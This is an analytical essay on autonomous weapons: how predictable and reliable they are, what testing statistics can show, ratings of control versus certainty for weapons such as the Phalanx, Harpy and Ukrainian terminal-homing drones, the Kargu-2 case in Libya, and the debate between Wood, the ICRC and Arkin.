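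Crews rarely know how many military vehicles are in an area. If intelligence officers can only narrow the number to between 20 and 100, the chance that a flagged vehicle is military could be anywhere from 49% to 84%. Better information about the area would make the crew more certain without any change to the weapon.

### Predictability, understandability and reliability

A weapon is predictable to the extent that people can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and understandable to the extent that they can grasp why it does it. Its reliability is how often it performs as intended. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes the common view that military AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can follow. A weapon can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. A mortar crew understands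 why a shell flies as it does, but can't say exactly where it will land in a gusting wind. The makers of an image classifier may be able to forecast its error rate on a familiar test without understanding how it sorts the images.

A weapon can also be predictable without being reliable. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that failure may be predictable. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood gives the example of missiles that home in on radio emissions. They generally fly at the strongest source in their field of view and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires one into an area with both, it may well hit the civilian transmitter. Wood says such missiles "predictably misbehave", and he blames the people who used them in the wrong place. Blaming them is fair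 if they knew, or could have found out, what was transmitting there.

Wood also claims that a reliable system must at least be predictable. That holds for results but not always for the way a machine reaches them. A strong chess program will beat nearly any human player, yet the player can't foresee its moves. Similarly, a drone might always destroy its assigned tank but take routes nobody could have predicted. Its operator would be certain that the drone would destroy the tank, but not of where it would fly or what it would hit if it crashed on the way.

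Understandability is most useful when people have to predict how a system will behave in conditions they haven't tested. Suppose engineers find that a classifier recognises tanks mainly by the heat of their engines. They can then predict that it will miss tanks parked overnight, even if nobody has tested this. If they know only that the classifier found 95% of the tanks in a trial, they cannot tell which new conditions would make it less reliable.

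Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Wood points out that an engineer may be able to predict precisely what a complex machine will do when a layperson can only guess. An assessor should therefore find out what the operator can foresee, since the engineer won't be there when the crew launches the weapon.

All three properties come in degrees. The ethicist Wendell Wallach writes in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable. He suggests that one could in theory express predictability as the probability that a weapon will behave as expected, within the limits of the task it was designed for. Holland Michel asks what level is appropriate for a given use and how anyone could ensure it. According to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, his recommendations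 include a common vocabulary and standard measures for grading predictability and understandability. Without such measures, a buyer can't compare two weapons whose makers both call them highly predictable.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the crew's uncertainty would remain even if the munition worked perfectly, because people and vehicles in the district move after launch. A convoy may leave, for example, or a farmer may stop next to an army lorry.

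Sensors also have limits. Wood notes that glare from snow hinders optical sensors and thick foliage masks heat. A weapon that was highly reliable an hour ago may become highly unreliable when a sandstorm arrives. A crew can allow for this if it knows how the weapon performs in each kind of weather, but an average doesn't show the difference.

Many newer weapons recognise targets with a learned classifier, software trained on example images to tell one kind of object from another. Nobody specified which features it should use, so it may fail on scenes that differ from the examples. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) calls such systems "brittle" and warns that they can fail unpredictably in real situations. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small changes in the input may cause chaotic changes in the output, and that there is usually no formal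 theory to guarantee how the system will behave. Testers can often anticipate which scenes may cause failures. If all the example images show clean tanks in summer, they know that muddy tanks under netting may be a problem, but not how the classifier will label them. UNIDIR (2021) uses the phrase "known unknown" for failures that arise from common problems with data.

An enemy will look for these gaps. It might put a heater inside a wooden tank, or cover an army lorry with a farmer's tarpaulin. Unlike bad weather, deception isn't random, so a mistake that happened once in a thousand trials can happen in every attack after the enemy learns how to cause it.

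Weapons that work together may be harder to predict than any one of them alone. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) ask what an armed drone will do when it loses contact with the rest of its swarm. They also think a swarm may arrive at its behaviour in a way so alien to people that nobody could oversee it at the time or easily reconstruct it later. Opposing systems also interact. For example, one side's drones might scatter whenever they detect a radar, while the other side's radars switch off whenever they detect a drone. Testing either system by itself would not show what happens when they meet.

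If a system keeps learning while in use, its test results can go out of date, which is the problem Lundgren and Wood raise about Article 36 reviews. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an American study, the *Summer Study on Autonomy*, which found existing methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that if a system can rewrite its own program during a mission, nobody can be certain after an attack which code it was running.

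How operators can reduce uncertainty depends on its source. More testing would show how well the classifier handles mud, but not where the farmer will stop. A shorter search makes the farmer less likely to arrive while it is under way, though operators would still not know how mud affects the classifier.

### Opaque systems

Wood and Rebera call a system opaque if people cannot see how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. Some systems are opaque *in practice*: a person could understand them, but the user lacks the training, or the system has too many connections for anyone to examine. Developers may also retrain a model every few weeks, replacing each version before anyone has finished reviewing it. Other systems are opaque *in principle*, for example because their internal layers have no meaning that people can identify. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems that learn from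 large datasets are opaque in both ways in core respects.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, accepts that nobody can ever be completely confident about how an opaque weapon will behave in a particular mission, but denies that this makes it untrustworthy. He argues that people have good reason to regard the weapon as capable and reliable if it has worked as intended in repeated tests under many different conditions. He adds that people are opaque too, and that soldiers trust each other without seeing into each other's minds.

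Engineers have tried to reduce opacity by building systems that explain their outputs. Wood doubts how much this helps, because the explanations may be just as hard to check as the system itself, and they are useful only to someone who already has grounds to trust them. But he accepts that they may help a commander decide what limits to set.

Wood would rather have operators treat an opaque machine as a handler treats a dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind but has trained the dog, knows its habits and can often sense when it is about to misbehave. He says pilots and tank commanders develop a similar feel for their machines, which makes the machines more predictable to them.

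Wood partly concedes a problem with this comparison in a footnote, where he says that familiarity may not translate directly into predictability and that some technical knowledge is necessary. A handler spends years with one dog and sees the result of almost every command, whereas the crew of a munition that destroys itself may never learn what it hit. The crew could launch fifty and know only that all fifty exploded, which would make them more confident without giving them better grounds for confidence. A software update can also change the weapon's behaviour overnight, so what the crew learned about the old version may no longer apply. The approach is more promising for a reusable drone that records its flights, provided someone shows the crew the drone's mistakes.

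Opacity matters more when nobody can intervene. Wood and Rebera imagine software that helps security services to identify threats and wrongly flags an unarmed person. If an officer decides how to respond, they can watch the video, see that the person has no weapon and do nothing. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, the mistake may lead directly to an attack. Wood and Rebera add that users may not know which mistakes are possible, so they may be unable to guard against them by limiting where the weapon operates.

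A crew can't exclude the scenes that confuse a weapon's classifier unless it knows which scenes those are. But limiting the area where the weapon operates can protect civilians even if the crew knows nothing about the classifier's weaknesses, as long as no civilians are in that area. The limit has to work independently of the classifier, for example through a navigation system that ends the flight at the boundary.

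For users with a limited understanding of an opaque system, Wood and Rebera recommend limits on time and area and cautious rules for when the weapon may attack. In their view, users who lack even a minimal understanding of its likely mistakes should not deploy it. They also think the default should be not to use an opaque system unless it clearly offers some improvement over the alternatives.

### What 300 successful trials prove

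Testing can give people good grounds for confidence without any insight into how a weapon works, but it takes many trials to establish that failures are rare. Suppose a weapon makes a serious mistake in a share p of attacks. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a weapon has an error rate of 1%, its chance of completing 300 trials without an error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. With a higher error rate, the chance is smaller. That is why 300 trials without an error support, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%. They don't show that the rate is zero, or that the next attack has a 95% chance of going well.

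As a rule of thumb, n trials without failure support an error rate below 3 ÷ n. The crew in the first district needed a false alarm rate of roughly 0.1%. To support a rate below that, testers would have to show the classifier about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a single mistake. A single mistake in 300 trials raises the lowest rate the data can support from 1% to about 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent for this to work. Testers who film the same lorry 300 times on the same afternoon learn very little about other lorries. The result also applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose a weapon may operate in five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three kinds of light, against four kinds of camouflage. That makes 240 combinations, and 300 trials of each would come to 72,000, which would still leave out any condition that nobody thought of. Testers can run fewer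 trials if they have good reason to think that some conditions make no difference, but then they are relying on that assumption as well as on the trials.

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of tests. Wood and colleagues describe how the German firm Helsing gave its Centaur software control of a Gripen fighter, with a person on board to supervise, in mock combat against a piloted Gripen. Helsing says the software can acquire decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. A simulator can produce rare situations on demand, but only those its designers know how to represent, so testers still have to check that the software behaves the same way in the air.

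Strictly, the 300 trials apply only to the software version that testers used. Repeating them all would be wasteful if an update changes only the display. But if an update retrains the classifier, the old trials are weak evidence about the new version, even though the weapon has the same name and looks the same from outside.

The formula assumes that mistakes occur at a fixed rate, so it can't account for an enemy's choices. To find out how a weapon responds to deception, testers need people who try hard to fool it. If those people spend weeks trying and still fail, that may be more reassuring than thousands of trials in which nobody tried to deceive it.

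Armed forces may also skip tests when they are in a hurry. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, the US directive on autonomy in weapons then in force allowed senior officials to request a waiver of its testing requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not of the legal review. Without test results, however, the lawyers have much less to review.

### Evidence from weapons in the field

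Public information about recognition systems in actual weapons mostly covers how their makers trained them and what they are supposed to do. Much of the rest is secret, as Wood and colleagues acknowledge. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace makes an anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, with software that can lock on to stationary targets in an emergency without the operator. The software was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people in the vehicles it hits.

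Their doubt is reasonable, but hours of film are a poor measure of training. If the developers chose the images to cover many vehicles, seasons and backgrounds, 800,000 might be enough. A hundred hours of one tank on one test range would be much less useful. An operator needs to know how often the missile locks on to the wrong object, and can't learn that from either figure.

Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. One firm, TAF Drones, says its module allows precise targeting even if the drone loses contact or the target is moving, but this sales claim doesn't include an error rate. Outsiders would also find errors hard to count, because when the link fails and the module takes over, the pilot may lose the video that would have shown what the drone hit.

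Recognition systems that only advise people have similar gaps. The American company Clearview AI has offered Ukraine facial recognition based on what it says are two billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues report that the system's overall reliability remains unclear.

Investigations of particular attacks, such as the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, provide better evidence about what can go wrong. But these investigations can't establish an error rate, because journalists investigate attacks that kill civilians and have little reason to examine the rest. An armed force could estimate the rate by taking a random sample of its attacks and comparing what each drone hit with what its operator intended to hit.

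### The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the ban would cover both the design and the use of these weapons. The reasoning starts from the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. Someone who can't foresee what a weapon will strike can neither direct it at a specific military objective nor limit its effects, so using it would be indiscriminate even if they meant no harm to civilians.

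In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC said it was essential to keep two parts of the draft: the prohibition on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and the duties to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions. The two support each other, because a state that has never tested a weapon in a town can hardly claim to anticipate its effects there.

Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, but a ban would give the people who carry out Article 36 reviews a specific question to answer. Each state would still judge its own weapons.

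Wood replies in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no weapon is reliable or unreliable in general. A rifle that works well in a temperate forest may jam in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. He therefore wants to assess a weapon's reliability for a particular task and a particular user. He expects these assessments to guide how people use autonomous weapons, not to justify blanket conclusions about them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes a related view of language models that advise commanders. It accepts that unpredictability may be inherent in such models but holds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

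Wood's argument works well against a ban on any weapon that sometimes behaves unexpectedly, since that would include rifles. It is weaker against the Red Cross's proposal, which also depends on how people use the weapon. Under both views, a crew could fire a radar-hunting missile into an empty desert but not into a city full of civilian transmitters. Wood also accepts that a "fundamentally or egregiously unpredictable" weapon would be impermissible. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to set these limits in a new rule or leave them to each state's testers and commanders.

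Wood and the ICRC disagree about weapons that attack people. Wood suggests that an autonomous system could clear an enemy trench without direct supervision if its users confined it to that trench and to a short period. He compares this with shelling the trench, which doesn't require the gunners to make new judgements as they fire. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law, because some of those people may be wounded or surrendering. Wood's limits make it very likely that everyone the system attacks is a soldier, or was one when the attack began, but they don't help users foresee whether a soldier will surrender during the attack or what the system will do then.

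Testing and limits can be enough in some settings. Limits work best where an area contains no civilians, and testing works best where conditions are stable and the enemy has little chance to interfere. The rural district with twenty military vehicles among a thousand is much harder. Shortening the search wouldn't remove the civilian traffic, and the crew would still have only an even chance of hitting a military vehicle. The crew should not launch the munition there unless it can find a smaller area with far fewer civilians or has good evidence of a much lower false alarm rate.

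## Rating real weapons for control and certainty separately

Moving the munition from a district with 20 military vehicles to one with 500 made its crew much more certain of hitting a military vehicle but gave them no more control over the weapon. Control and certainty also vary separately from one weapon to another. The table rates eight cases, assuming that each weapon works, its crew knows it well, and it is used in a setting its designers had in mind.

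"Launch" here means the moment when people commit the weapon to an attack. A ship's crew does this by switching its gun to automatic, and a drone pilot does it by releasing a missile or marking an object for the software to follow. Control before launch is high if people choose one object, medium if they can choose only a class of objects or a rough aim point, and low if they choose only a place. Control after launch is high if they have time to watch the attack and can still stop it. The certainty ratings describe what people have good reason to expect at launch.

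| Case | Control before launch | Control after launch | Certainty about the kind of target | Certainty about the individual target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided artillery shell | Medium: gunners choose an aim point, but shells scatter around it | None | Medium: it depends on what else is near the aim point | Low at long range |
| Anti-personnel mine | Low: soldiers choose the spot, but not who steps there or when | None, short of digging it up | Low: a person, who may be a soldier or a child | Low |
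| Ship's defence gun in automatic mode | Medium: the crew sets speeds and sectors | Low for each shot, though the crew can stop further firing | High: a fast object heading for the ship | Low: nobody knows which missile will come |
| Harpy | Medium: the crew sets the radar types and the area | None | High: a transmitting radar of a listed type | Low if the area has several |
| Anti-radar missile fired at a known radar | High: the crew picks the radar | None | High if there is no other strong transmitter nearby | High, on the same condition |
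| Harop, a later version of the Harpy, with an operator watching | Medium: the crew sets the area and what to look for | High: the operator can abort until seconds before impact | Medium | Low |
| Drone that homes on a vehicle its pilot marked, after jamming cuts the link | High: the pilot marks the vehicle | None | As good as the pilot's identification | Fairly high, if the software keeps hold of the vehicle |
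| Missile from a remotely piloted aircraft | High: the crew picks the object and may watch it for hours | Low: with laser guidance, the crew has a few seconds to steer it aside | As good as the crew's identification | High |

These ratings would change with the setting. A Harpy crew that knows of only one radar in the area can be nearly certain which one the weapon will attack, and a shell fired at a lone tank in a desert will not hit a civilian car.

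### The defence gun and the Kabul strike

According to Boulanin, the Phalanx, an American close-in gun, applies three tests to an object on its radar. The object must be coming closer, be on a predicted path to hit whatever the gun is defending, and be moving at a speed between two limits that the crew can adjust. Very few civilian objects at sea pass all three tests, so the crew can be confident about the kind of thing the gun will shoot at, even though nobody chooses the individual missile and there may be no time to veto a shot. But the tests don't establish that the object is hostile. A friendly jet flying fast towards the ship could pass them, and close-in guns rarely carry equipment for checking an aircraft's identity, so the crew's certainty also depends on keeping friendly aircraft away.

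A remotely piloted strike can have the opposite combination. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone crew fired a missile at a car in Kabul after the military had followed it for hours. The military believed that the driver was preparing a bomb attack for the local branch of Islamic State. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake in September.

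People made every important decision in the Kabul strike. They chose the car and had hours to reconsider, and the missile hit it, but they were wrong about what it was. Their expectation was precise but badly founded, and close control over the weapon did not correct it. Work cites an analysis of combat operations in Afghanistan which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused, and that human operators made most of these misidentifications.

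The gun's crew can therefore be surer than the drone's crew of what kind of target they are attacking, even though they have far less control over each attack. One reason is that the gun's targets are easier to identify. Speed and direction are enough to pick out an incoming missile, but no sensor measurement distinguishes an aid worker's car from a bomber's.

### A missile, a munition and a mine

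The American HARM is an anti-radar missile that, like the Harpy, homes in on a radar's transmissions. Crews cannot control either weapon after launch. Scharre and Horowitz compare their flight times. With a range of 90 km and a speed of over 1,200 km/h, the HARM flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 km at 185 km/h, which takes about 2.7 hours. A lorry carrying a radar at 40 km/h could travel 3 km during the HARM's flight and 108 km during the Harpy's.

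The HARM is useful only if its crew already knows of a particular radar to fire it at, because it would run out of fuel before it could search for one. Its short flight therefore makes the crew choose an individual target and gives them good reason to expect the missile to hit it. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition may have no better sensor or software than a guided missile. The difference in certainty comes mainly from how long each weapon flies and how large an area it covers.

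The soldiers who lay a mine know how it works and where it is, but not who will tread on it. A defence gun also follows a simple rule, but its rule excludes most civilian objects, while a mine's pressure switch excludes only people and animals that are too light to set it off. Scharre and Horowitz add that an army must keep accurate records and hold the ground to keep control of its mines. If it retreats and loses the map, it also loses what little certainty it had, because nobody knows where the mines are any more.

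Bombs show how guidance can improve certainty without adding any power to intervene. Armed forces measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half of all shots fall. Work puts it at 3,300 feet for American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War, and says modern guided weapons miss by tens of feet or less on average. If misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is

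1 − 2^(−(r ÷ CEP)²).

A wartime bomb had about one chance in 1,600 of landing within 100 feet of its aim point. If a thousand were dropped, the chance that at least one would land that close was slightly less than even. A single bomb with a CEP of 30 feet has a chance of over 99.9% of doing so, even if its crew, like the wartime crew, can't call it back.

Scharre and Horowitz count greater accuracy as a gain in human control. It is a gain before launch, because a crew that can reliably hit one building can choose between buildings. Since accuracy improves both certainty and this early control, an assessor shouldn't expect the table's columns to be completely unrelated.

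### Terminal homing in Ukraine

Ukrainian drones with "last mile" modules, which let them finish an attack after jamming, offer less late control but more certainty. In February 2026, Wood and colleagues distinguished two uses of this kind of autonomy. In one, the software makes the final choice of target within limits that people have set. In the other, autonomy is a fail-safe for when the connection breaks. They note that drones with this fail-safe will often not act as autonomous weapons, though they can.

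Armies want the modules because they let drones hit targets after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Suppose pilots mark 100 vehicles, and jamming cuts the link in 60 of the attacks. The pilots hit 80% of the vehicles when the link holds. Every jammed drone misses without a module, but with one, the software stays on the marked vehicle and hits it 70% of the time.

| | Hits with the link working | Hits after jamming | Total |
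|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 32 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 32 |
| With module | 32 of 40 | 42 of 60 | 74 |

When a pilot marks a vehicle, the chance of hitting it is 74% with the module and 32% without. In the 60 jammed attacks, the pilot can't call off the drone if a bus pulls up beside the target. Jamming removes that power with or without the module, but a drone with the module goes on to attack. A drone without one would probably crash somewhere, which may also endanger civilians, though less predictably.

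The modules can still reduce control overall. Pilots may not launch an ordinary drone if they know jamming will defeat it, but with a module they will launch into the same jamming and accept that they can't stop the attack. A pilot could also hand over to the software while the link still works, to start on the next target.

This only helps if the software keeps tracking the object that the pilot marked. If it loses a lorry behind a building and picks up another, the drone will attack a similar-looking vehicle that the pilot didn't choose. In the Russian strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, software apparently chose what to hit. Software also takes over at the end with Wood's fail-safe, but only after a person has picked the individual object. An investigator who finds a homing module in the wreckage therefore still has to establish who or what marked the target.

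### Testing three claims about autonomy

**Autonomy is less control.** Being impossible to stop is a poor sign of autonomy. Nobody can stop the Harpy, which selects its own targets, but nobody can stop a shell, a HARM or a jammed drone that homes on a marked vehicle either, and people choose what those are aimed at. The defence gun also selects its own targets, yet its crew can switch it off. The Harpy and the gun in automatic mode are alike in that no person picks the individual object they attack.

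The claim is true of that one choice, but in that case it mostly restates the definition of an autonomous weapon. People don't necessarily have less control overall, because they may be able to set tight limits beforehand or stop the weapon later.

The gun is a clear counterexample to the claim that autonomy is less certainty about the kind of target. The claim is more plausible for the individual target, because people who don't choose the target usually don't know which one it will be. An exception is a Harpy launched where the crew knows there is only one radar.

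The high ratings for the gun and the Harpy also depend heavily on where armed forces have been willing to use them. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints a statement to the UN talks in August 2021 in which the Red Cross said that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, under close supervision and in places without civilians. Boulanin found a similar pattern among Israeli loitering munitions that have both autonomous and operator-controlled modes. Users seemed to reserve full autonomy for attacks on air defences and preferred to have an operator for targets such as armoured vehicles. A weapon can detect a radar by its transmissions, whereas someone has to recognise a vehicle from its appearance. If armies started to use full autonomy against vehicles in towns, the certainty ratings would fall, so the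 table doesn't show that autonomy is compatible with certainty everywhere.

**Autonomy is the loss of both control and certainty.** The mine fits this definition best because it is rated "low" or "none" in every column, although many people hesitate to call it autonomous. The Harpy fits in part, since its crew lacks late control but knows the kind of target well. People who design and buy weapons often accept less control only because they have more certainty, or the reverse. A definition that requires both losses would therefore probably miss many of the weapons that armed forces choose to make autonomous.

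### Whether predicting a weapon amounts to controlling it

A sceptic could object that the table counts the same thing twice, because control is simply certainty together with a free choice to activate the weapon. An artillery officer who knows where a shell will land controls what it hits by deciding whether and when to fire. By the same reasoning, an operator who can predict exactly what a Harpy will do controls it by choosing when to launch it, and a recall signal would add no control. Work holds a related view that the standard of human judgement is met if the weapon selects and attacks its target as part of a sequence tied directly to a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack.

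The objection succeeds in some cases. If an area contains one radar and no civilians, and the flight lasts a few minutes, launching a Harpy there is hardly different from aiming at that radar, because the operator has effectively determined the target.

But people can predict an outcome without being able to choose it. Suppose there are three radars, and the crew knows that the Harpy will attack the one beside a clinic because that type comes first on its list. If the crew can't change the list, it can refuse to launch, but it can't make the weapon attack one of the others. A gunner could aim at any of the three. Both can foresee the result of their action, but the gunner has more results to choose from. A farmer who watches soldiers bury a mine can predict what it will do as well as they can, but had no say in where it went.

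People can also have control without being able to predict much. A pilot who flies a drone through gusting wind can't foresee its path, but keeps correcting it and still reaches the target. An operator watching through a Harop's camera needs to notice a bus driving up in time, but doesn't need to have foreseen it. At launch this operator may know very little about the individual target, which is why the table rates the Harop low on this. The operator can make up for that by waiting and looking again, and may know a great deal by the final dive.

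A crew may also change its mind after launch. Boulanin reports that a newer Harpy can loiter for nine hours. If the two sides agree on a ceasefire in the second hour, the crew may be unable to prevent an attack it no longer wants, even if it predicted the weapon's behaviour perfectly.

Control and certainty are only partly independent, because control requires some certainty. An operator who has no idea what a weapon will do next, or what the abort button does, can't use the button purposefully. A person can, however, be certain what a weapon will do without having any control over it.

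### What the power to intervene adds

How much an abort button helps depends on how often there is a mistake to stop, whether the operator notices it, and whether the order then works:

mistakes prevented = mistakes about to happen × chance of noticing × chance that the order takes effect in time.

Suppose 10 attacks in 100 are about to hit the wrong object. If the operator notices 60% of these mistakes and the order to stop works 80% of the time, intervention prevents about five of them. The military in Kabul had the power to call off the strike, but it was unlikely to notice the mistake because it trusted its own identification. Buying a better radio doesn't help an army whose operators can't recognise mistakes. With a jammed drone, the order has no chance of working, however alert the pilot is.

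Operators may also stop attacks that should have gone ahead, which the formula leaves out. Limits can sometimes do more good than the abort button. For example, a smaller search area might cut the number of wrong attacks from 10 to three, and jamming can't undo it. The army could use both measures.

Human control is most valuable where nobody can be certain enough beforehand what kind of target a weapon will attack. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, finds people by their heat and movement and so can't tell a soldier from a civilian. Its makers first designed it to carry out the whole attack by itself. According to Boulanin, prospective buyers feared that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes in which a person approves or supervises the shooting. The company later said that all its customers at the time had set the gun to require a person's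 approval.

Other weapons act too quickly for one person to approve each attack. Work describes an American anti-tank weapon that releases 40 small warheads, called skeets, over a group of vehicles. Each skeet then picks a vehicle and attacks it within seconds, so approving every attack would take 40 operators. Work warns that requiring real-time supervision in every case could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which would harm more civilians. The argument is good for skeets, because a person has just chosen the group of vehicles and little can change in a few seconds, but it is much weaker for a munition that searches for hours.

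Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when nobody can intervene. Israel's Trophy system protects armoured vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles and rockets. According to Boulanin, published details suggest that when Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it shuts down if the link to its operator fails. The Ukrainian fail-safe modules carry on instead. Shutting down leaves the vehicle exposed but prevents an attack that nobody can stop. Carrying on is easier to justify when a person has already marked the target and only seconds of flight remain.

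### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Rating a weapon's design is easier than rating how someone used it. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that attacks by diving into its target. KPBS (2021) reports that people can operate it manually or let it work autonomously. In 2020, the forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. The UN document *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) accompanied a final report on the conflict, and a few sentences in that report led newspapers to ask whether robots had begun to hunt people.

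In the passage that Rešlová reprints, the panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without needing a data connection, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons made which attacks. The autonomous systems may also have had a data connection even if they didn't need one. And "find" could mean finding a vehicle again after a pilot had marked it, or searching for any vehicle.

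| What may have happened | Control after launch | Certainty about the individual target |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steered the drone until impact | High | High |
| A pilot marked a target and the software homed in on it | Little or none | Fairly high |
| The software searched the area and picked a target | Little or none | Low |

The evidence about deaths is no firmer. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not state for certain that such systems killed anyone. James Vincent's article in The Verge, which Rešlová also reprints, says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" as a result of the attacks. But in the panel's text, those words follow a mention of the Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally refer to those systems. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, noted that the same fighting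 involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

Statements from the manufacturer, STM, do little to settle whether the drone can strike autonomously. STM advertised machine-learning software that could respond to moving or stationary targets, including people. After the UN report came out, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements could be true if the software only follows a target that a person has picked and approved. But STM had a commercial motive for the first claim and a reputational one for the second.

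Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel had strongly implied that the drones used machine learning in the attack. He also said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether someone is using it manually or autonomously, because the difference is in the programming. A video of the attack would therefore show very little about how the drone was being used. An investigator would need the drone's settings and flight log, the operators' orders, and a record of any radio signals between them and the drone. Radio silence would be consistent with both a drone homing on a marked lorry and one that had picked the lorry itself, so the investigator would also have to find out whether anyone had marked the lorry before the signal stopped.

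## Comparing the errors of human and machine decisions

Even if an investigator in Libya established that a Kargu-2's software had picked the lorry it hit, that would not show whether a person would have chosen better. People also make terrible mistakes, as in the Kabul strike, and some researchers argue that machines could make fewer. This argument is hard to test because the comparison can easily be set up to favour one side.

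### Conditions for a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, the person and the machine have the same task, information and time, and their errors are counted the same way. The machine is also compared with whatever the armed force would otherwise use. Software that sorts photographs of tanks and lorries better than a pilot isn't necessarily better at the pilot's job, which includes deciding whether to attack a tank parked beside a school. If an officer has two seconds and one blurred image while the software has three sensors, the console may have caused the officer's errors.

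The definition of an error can change the result of the comparison. In an invented example, an area contains 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, and there are four ways of choosing which to attack.

| Who chooses | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles attacked | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Software alone | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Crew checks the software's choices, with plenty of time | 10 | 6 | 16 |
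| Crew checks the software's choices in two seconds each | 3 | 15 | 18 |

The software misses fewer tanks and makes fewer errors overall than the crew alone, but it attacks twice as many civilian vehicles. The choice between them therefore depends on whether someone is more worried about missing a tank or killing civilians. Counting vehicles may not be enough, since hitting a full bus is much worse than hitting an empty van.

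The last two rows are often the realistic alternative. An army whose crews already have targeting software should compare a new autonomous weapon with those crews, not with people who have only binoculars. Having a person check the software helps little when the crew is rushed, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

Even records of real attacks can mislead, because armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against targets that are easy to recognise. Suppose people make errors in 1% of easy attacks and 10% of hard ones, and machines in 2% and 20%. If machines carry out 900 easy attacks and 100 hard ones, they make 38 errors. If people carry out 100 easy attacks and 900 hard ones, they make 91. The machines make fewer than half as many errors, although they are worse at both kinds of attack.

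The comparison should also use a realistic account of human decisions. A commander who sends a patrol into a town delegates the choice of targets, just as a commander who launches a Harpy does. The patrol's commander can't know whom the soldiers will meet or which of them will panic. Soldiers can radio back with a question or object to an order that no longer makes sense, so delegating to them usually leaves more chances to correct a mistake. But both cases involve uncertainty, and this counts against the machine only if its uncertainty is greater or harder to limit.

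### Arkin's case for machines

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes that he doesn't expect autonomous weapons to behave perfectly but is convinced that "they can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". He gives six reasons, several of which don't require a machine that selects its own targets.

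| Advantage that Arkin expects | Could people have it without an autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|
| The machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain | Largely, since the pilot of a remote drone is also out of danger |
| Better sensors | Yes, if the sensors feed a display |
| No anger, fear or frustration | Only in part |
| No habit of fitting new information to an existing belief | In part, with training or an independent second opinion |
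| Faster use of information from many sources | In part, since software can combine the data but a person still needs time to decide |
| Independent monitoring of misconduct by its own side | Yes, since a camera doesn't need a weapon |

The first reason is a good one. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and may die by waiting. An unmanned vehicle can wait. However, this advantage comes from removing the person from danger, which a remotely operated vehicle does just as well. Being out of danger also doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The drone crew that mistakenly fired at the car in Kabul was in no danger. Arkin also describes how killing from far away can make people less aware that they are killing anyone.

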